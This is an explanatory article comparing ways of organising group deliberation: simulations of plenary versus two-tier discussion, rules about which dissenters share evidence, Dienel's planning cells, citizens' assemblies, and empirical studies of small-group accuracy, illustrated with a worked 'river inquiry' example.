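
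In the two-tier form, representatives take over halfway through. Each representative is a new simulated person who asks random members of their cell for the strongest reason the member has that the representative doesn't. Once they have seven reasons each, the 13 representatives share them with each other for the remaining steps. Berger and colleagues then compared the proportion of representatives who had the correct answer with the proportion of people in the plenary who did. The table shows the results when people forget nothing and the variance of the reasons' strengths is 1.

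| Length of discussion | More accurate form | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | Two-tier | about 4% |
| 30 steps | Two-tier | 0.7% |
| 100 steps | Plenary | 4.6% |
| 1,000 steps | Plenary | 6.3% |

The representatives do well in short discussions because a strong reason is better evidence of the overall balance than a weak one. After five steps, someone in the plenary has at most 12 reasons, most of them not especially strong. By a rough calculation, 12 random reasons out of 500 point to the correct answer about 55% of the time, while seven reasons that a representative has collected from the members' strongest do so about 57% of the time, before the representatives talk to each other.

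In long discussions, the plenary benefits from having more evidence. Its 169 members start with about 454 of the 500 reasons, while the 13 representatives have at most 91 between them and can't go back to their cells for more.

The two-tier form keeps its lead longer when a few reasons are much stronger than the rest. The plenary had overtaken it by step 50 when the variance in strength was 1, and by step 200 when the variance was 10, though in the second case the two were practically tied at step 1,000. When the variance was 100, the plenary never overtook it.

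Small groups also let more people speak. In 100 steps, members of the plenary make 100 statements, so at least 69 of them never speak. In the two-tier form, cell members make 650 statements in the first 50 steps, and the representatives make another 50 in the next 50. No individual hears more than in the plenary, but the cells bring out many more reasons for the representatives to choose from.

### Does hearing less help with hard questions?

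Berger and colleagues also report that the two-tier form does better on hard questions, where the reasons for and against are almost balanced. They attribute this to the plenary "overfitting", or relying too heavily on the reasons it has heard, which are only some of the 500. They say the representatives avoid this by leaving out the weaker reasons.

This explanation doesn't fit the model, in which unheard reasons are equally likely to favour either side, whatever the heard reasons favour. The best guess is therefore always the side favoured by the total of all the heard reasons. In the river inquiry, the five known items total −0.5, which favours innocence. If there are two more unknown items, each with a weight of 0.4 and equally likely to point either way, the total still favours innocence unless both point to guilt, which happens a quarter of the time. Someone who kept only the two strongest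 known items, the solvent report and the mud samples, would have a total of +1.9 and choose guilt, which would be wrong three times out of four.

Discarding reasons also doesn't help when the overall balance is close. Suppose we know that all 500 reasons add up to either +1 or −1, and that those we have heard add up to +5. The unheard reasons must then add up to −4 or −6. Since each is as likely to be positive as negative, their sum is more likely to be −4, which is closer to zero. The overall total is therefore more likely to be +1, the side that the heard reasons support.

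The statistical evidence for the effect is also weak. Berger and colleagues used the difficulty of the question and the variance of the reasons to predict how much better the two-tier form did in each of 56,000 runs. Both predictors were statistically significant, as even tiny effects can be with so many runs, but together they explained only 0.4% of the variation. Everyone's accuracy approaches 50% as the balance approaches zero, so the plenary's lead in long discussions should shrink on hard questions anyway. These results give a group facing a close question no reason to hear less evidence.

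### Limited memory

The two-tier form has a clearer advantage when people can remember only a few reasons. Berger and colleagues set the limit at seven and tried two rules for what people forget when they hear an eighth. Under the first, people forget the weakest of the eight. Under the second, they work out which side the eight reasons support when taken together, and forget the weakest reason against that side.

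These rules can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the members of the river committee can each remember four items, and everyone hears all five.

| What people forget | Remaining weight | Belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| The weakest item (E's dead fish) | +0.2 | 0.55 |
| The weakest item against their view (A's solvent report) | −3.5 | 0.03 |

Under the second rule, they forget the strongest item because it is the only one against their view. They reach the verdict the full evidence supports, but are far too sure of it.

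When people forgot their weakest reasons, the two-tier form was ahead of the plenary in short discussions, by 1.4% to 13% after five steps, and tied with it in long ones. The tie makes sense because everyone in the plenary then keeps only strong reasons, much as the representatives do.

When people forgot reasons against their view, the two-tier form was still ahead of the plenary after 1,000 steps, by 0.7% to 4.8%. Berger and colleagues write that the plenary did better in only two of 56,000 runs, and neither difference was significant. They probably mean two of 56 combinations of settings, with 1,000 runs each, since a significance test compares averages over many runs.

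With this kind of forgetting, both the plenary and the cells usually settled within ten steps, and nobody changed their mind after step 90. The representatives started with a new mixture of reasons, so their opinions could change again. To check whether the representatives did better only because they had collected the strongest reasons, Berger and colleagues had them collect mostly reasons that agreed with the first one they heard. The results didn't change significantly, which suggests that the improvement came from the second discussion itself.

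A real committee can also overcome limited memory by writing each item on a board everyone can see. The plenary would then resemble the one with unlimited memory, which does better than the two-tier form if it has enough time.

### Speaking only to change the outcome

Explaining evidence takes time, so a group might ask for it only from people who disagree with the current majority. Ding and Pivato (2021), in *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, study this rule in a group that can easily take a straw vote but can't easily see why people vote as they do. They assume that every item of evidence is equally strong and that people share only items that support their current opinion.

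The result depends on whether the dissenters speak one at a time or all at once. Suppose P, Q and R each have one item of evidence for "yes", S and T each have one for "no", and U has none. The full evidence favours "yes" by three items to two.

If all the dissenters speak at once, S and T both share their items after the first straw vote. P, Q and R now each see two items for "no" and only their own for "yes", so they change their minds. Everyone then votes "no", so nobody has a reason to speak, even though P, Q and R still have unshared evidence for "yes".

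Undecided members also count as dissenters, because they don't share the majority's opinion. If only one dissenter speaks before each new straw vote, the discussion might go as follows.

| Who speaks | Items shared, yes–no | Lean "yes" | Lean "no" | Undecided | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 0–0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| S | 0–1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| P | 1–1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| T | 1–2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | No |
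| Q | 2–2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Yes |

The group now reaches the right verdict. Ding and Pivato prove that a group always does when dissenters speak one at a time, if three conditions hold. No two people can have the same item of evidence. At least one person's own evidence must be evenly balanced, as U's is. If the group starts with public evidence that favours one side, at least one person must disagree with it. When all the dissenters speak at once, their proof covers only groups with at most four people whose own evidence favours a side, and only under further conditions.

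The guarantee covers only the verdict, not what the members believe. In the example, five of the six members end up undecided, although the full evidence favours "yes". The rule also saves little time here, because the group still hears four of the five items.

In the river inquiry, where the items differ in strength, the rule fails even if people speak one at a time. A, the only dissenter at first, shares the solvent report. This shifts the other four toward a guilty verdict, as it did when A spoke first under the strongest-item rule. Everyone now agrees, so the discussion ends after one statement with a unanimous but wrong verdict. A committee that wants to use this rule should first check that nobody, including people who agree with the majority, has unshared evidence against the majority view.

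### Who speaks first

Chingoma and Haret (2023), in *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure*, study similar rules and give an even simpler example of how they can fail. Three people choose between two options, and the better option is the one with more items of evidence in its favour. The first two people each have one item for the better option, and the third has one for the better option and two for the worse. The third person is outvoted and so shares both items for the worse option, but withholds the item for the better one. The other two change their minds, and the worse option wins unanimously, although the better one has three items in its favour and the worse one has two.

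A large enough margin of evidence prevents such failures. When *n* people each have different items of evidence and speak only if they strictly prefer another option to the current winner, the better option is certain to win if it has at least *n* times as many items as the next best. This is because at least one person must then have as many items for the better option as there are in total for the next best. With any smaller margin, some way of dividing the evidence makes the group fail.

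For ten people and 30 items of evidence for the worse option, the guarantee requires 300 items for the better one. But when Chingoma and Haret simulated such groups, the better option won almost every time once it had about 90 items, when the evidence for each option was spread among people in a similar way. Groups did worse when evidence for the better option was spread fairly evenly but a few people had much of the evidence for the worse one. Those few were in the minority, so they spoke, and what they said could outweigh what each of the others knew.

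If people take turns speaking, the order can change the verdict. Suppose P, Q, R, S and T from the earlier example each name the option they prefer, and give evidence only if they disagree with the option that is currently ahead. If P, Q and R go first, they all say "yes" without giving evidence. S and T then give both pieces of evidence for "no", and everyone votes "no". If they speak in the reverse order, "yes" wins.

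Chingoma and Haret prove that when there are two options and nobody starts undecided, the better option wins if the supporters of the worse one speak first. To use this result, a chair would have to know already which option is better, and would then have little need for the discussion.

They also propose a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. The first speaker names an option and gives one item for it. After that, people add a nomination and an item if they are dissatisfied with the leading option, and otherwise pass. Nominations stay on the tally from one round to the next, so the numbers of items shared for the two options never differ by more than one. With two options, the better one wins in any speaking order, provided that undecided people also speak up for the trailing option.

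To see why, suppose the discussion stopped with the worse option ahead or tied. The shared items are almost balanced, so anyone with more unshared items for the better option than for the worse one would still want to speak. Since the discussion has stopped, nobody has more unshared items for the better option. The better option therefore can't have more items overall, which contradicts the assumption that it is better.

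If undecided people keep quiet, the rule can fail with only three members. The first shares a piece of evidence for the worse option. The other two each have one piece of evidence for the better option, so they become undecided and say nothing. With three or more options, the rule can fail even if undecided people speak.

A chair could apply the same idea by asking for evidence on each side in turn. Since real pieces of evidence differ in strength, the chair would have to ask everyone, whatever their current opinion, and continue until no one had more evidence for either side. In the river inquiry, this takes only five statements and gives everyone all the evidence.

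### Planning cells

The sociologist Peter Dienel developed the *planning cell* in Germany in the 1970s to involve ordinary people in public decisions. About 25 people, selected at random, spend four days hearing from experts and interest groups and working out recommendations. Dienel explains in *Die Planungszelle* (2002) that the participants spend most of this time in groups of five, with no facilitator present. The groups change several times a day, partly to stop anyone from becoming a permanent opinion leader. Vergne's *Portrait of A Pioneer* (2005), based on an interview with Dienel, adds that the idea of working in groups of five came only after the first trials.

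Changing the groups between sessions can spread evidence quickly. Suppose 25 people each have one item, meet in groups of five, and pass on everything they know. After the first session, each person has the five items from their own group. If every group in the second session includes one person from each of the first groups, everyone then has all 25. A complete network would achieve this in one round, but here nobody talks to more than four people at a time. An assembly of 100 people at tables of seven would need at least three sessions, because after two sessions nobody could have more than 49 items.

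If 25 people meet in groups of five, each person meets four of the other 24 per session, so it takes at least six sessions for everyone to meet everyone else. Six are enough if the organisers plan the groups carefully. If they assign people at random each time, any two people have a one in six chance of meeting in each session, so about a third of pairs still won't have met after six.

Items spread this quickly only if people repeat what they heard in earlier groups, and the hidden-profile experiments suggest that people often don't mention facts that only a few of them know. A written list of the items that members carry from group to group would help.

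Small groups give everyone more time to talk. Dienel reports an average of 3,700 relevant contributions per cell of 25 people, or 148 per person. If these were all made in groups of five, one meeting of all 25 at the same pace would have allowed about 30 per person.

According to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, each small group then presents its recommendations to all 25 members of the cell, who give the recommendations points or vote on them. Every group's conclusions reach everyone at once, but evidence that a group leaves out of its presentation can be lost. As in Berger and colleagues' model, much depends on what people select for the next stage.

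### Many cells on the same question

Most projects use several planning cells. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes a Bavarian project on consumer protection with 18 cells and 425 participants in five places. Berger and colleagues give planning cells as a close real-world example of their two-tier form, but Hendriks describes a different second stage. The organisers combine the cells' results into a report, and participants nominated by each cell check and approve the drafts. Representatives do not hold a second discussion to exchange their cells' evidence and reconsider the question. In Berger and colleagues' simulations, that discussion was the stage that helped most when people forgot evidence against their views.

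Another advantage of separate cells is reliability, and Dienel recommends using as many as possible for this reason. Suppose each cell follows its first speaker, who is right 80% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of five independent cells is then right 94.2% of the time. If the cells exchanged opinions before voting, they could lose this advantage.

However, all the cells in a project hear the same information, so if an expert's presentation leaves out an important fact, it can mislead all 18 in the same way. Adding more cells protects against accidents in the discussion but not against mistakes in the briefing. Organisers could reduce this risk by letting some cells choose their own experts, as participants in Danish consensus conferences do from a list, though this would make the cells' results harder to compare.

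### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies also move people between small tables and the full meeting. The standards in *Structured deliberation*, from the British participation charity Involve, call for members to talk with as many of the others as possible and to hear from the whole assembly in plenary sessions. The tables have facilitators, who can ask quiet members what they know, but a bad facilitator can steer the discussion. Planning cells have no facilitators at their tables, partly to avoid this danger, according to nexus Institut's *Planning Cells with Hans-Liudger Dienel*.

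Organisers also try to mix people with different backgrounds. *A New Heuristic Algorithm for Balanced Deliberation Groups* (2024) describes how the organisers of the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland used political views, age and gender to arrange the tables on one weekend. Mixing people by political view counteracts homophily. But the more characteristics organisers try to balance at every table, the fewer seating plans are possible, and the same people may meet repeatedly. The paper's algorithm is therefore designed to balance the tables while giving people as many new contacts as possible.

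### What researchers have measured

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) gives the most direct evidence that discussion in small groups can make a crowd more accurate. A live audience of more than 5,000 people answered general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Some of them then formed 280 groups of five, which had a minute to agree on each answer. The average of the groups' answers was 49% more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first answers. Because the groups talked separately, an error in one didn't spread to the others.

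This supports using separate small groups, but the experiment compared them with people who had not yet talked, not with one large discussion. Participants were also answering questions that called for numerical estimates. So we can't conclude from it whether an assembly would combine the evidence on a complicated policy better at small tables than in a full session.

Studies of real assemblies have mostly not measured whether the group reached the truth. Dienel reports that 75% of participants in a project in the city of Neuss said unprompted that their ideas had changed. This suggests that they listened, but people can also change their minds in the wrong direction, as the river committee did.

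*Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, the Scottish Government's research report on that assembly, found that 97% of the members' contributions it analysed didn't mention any expert opinion. In the first weekend 40% did, but in three of the other six weekends none did. Members may still have used what they learned from experts without mentioning them. But if members don't say where a claim comes from, others can't tell whether two people who make it are relying on the same presentation.

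Researchers could test these arrangements more directly by giving assemblies practice questions with known answers and dividing the relevant facts among the members. They could then compare tables with fixed membership, tables with changing membership and a single plenary, and record which facts reached each person and how the group voted.
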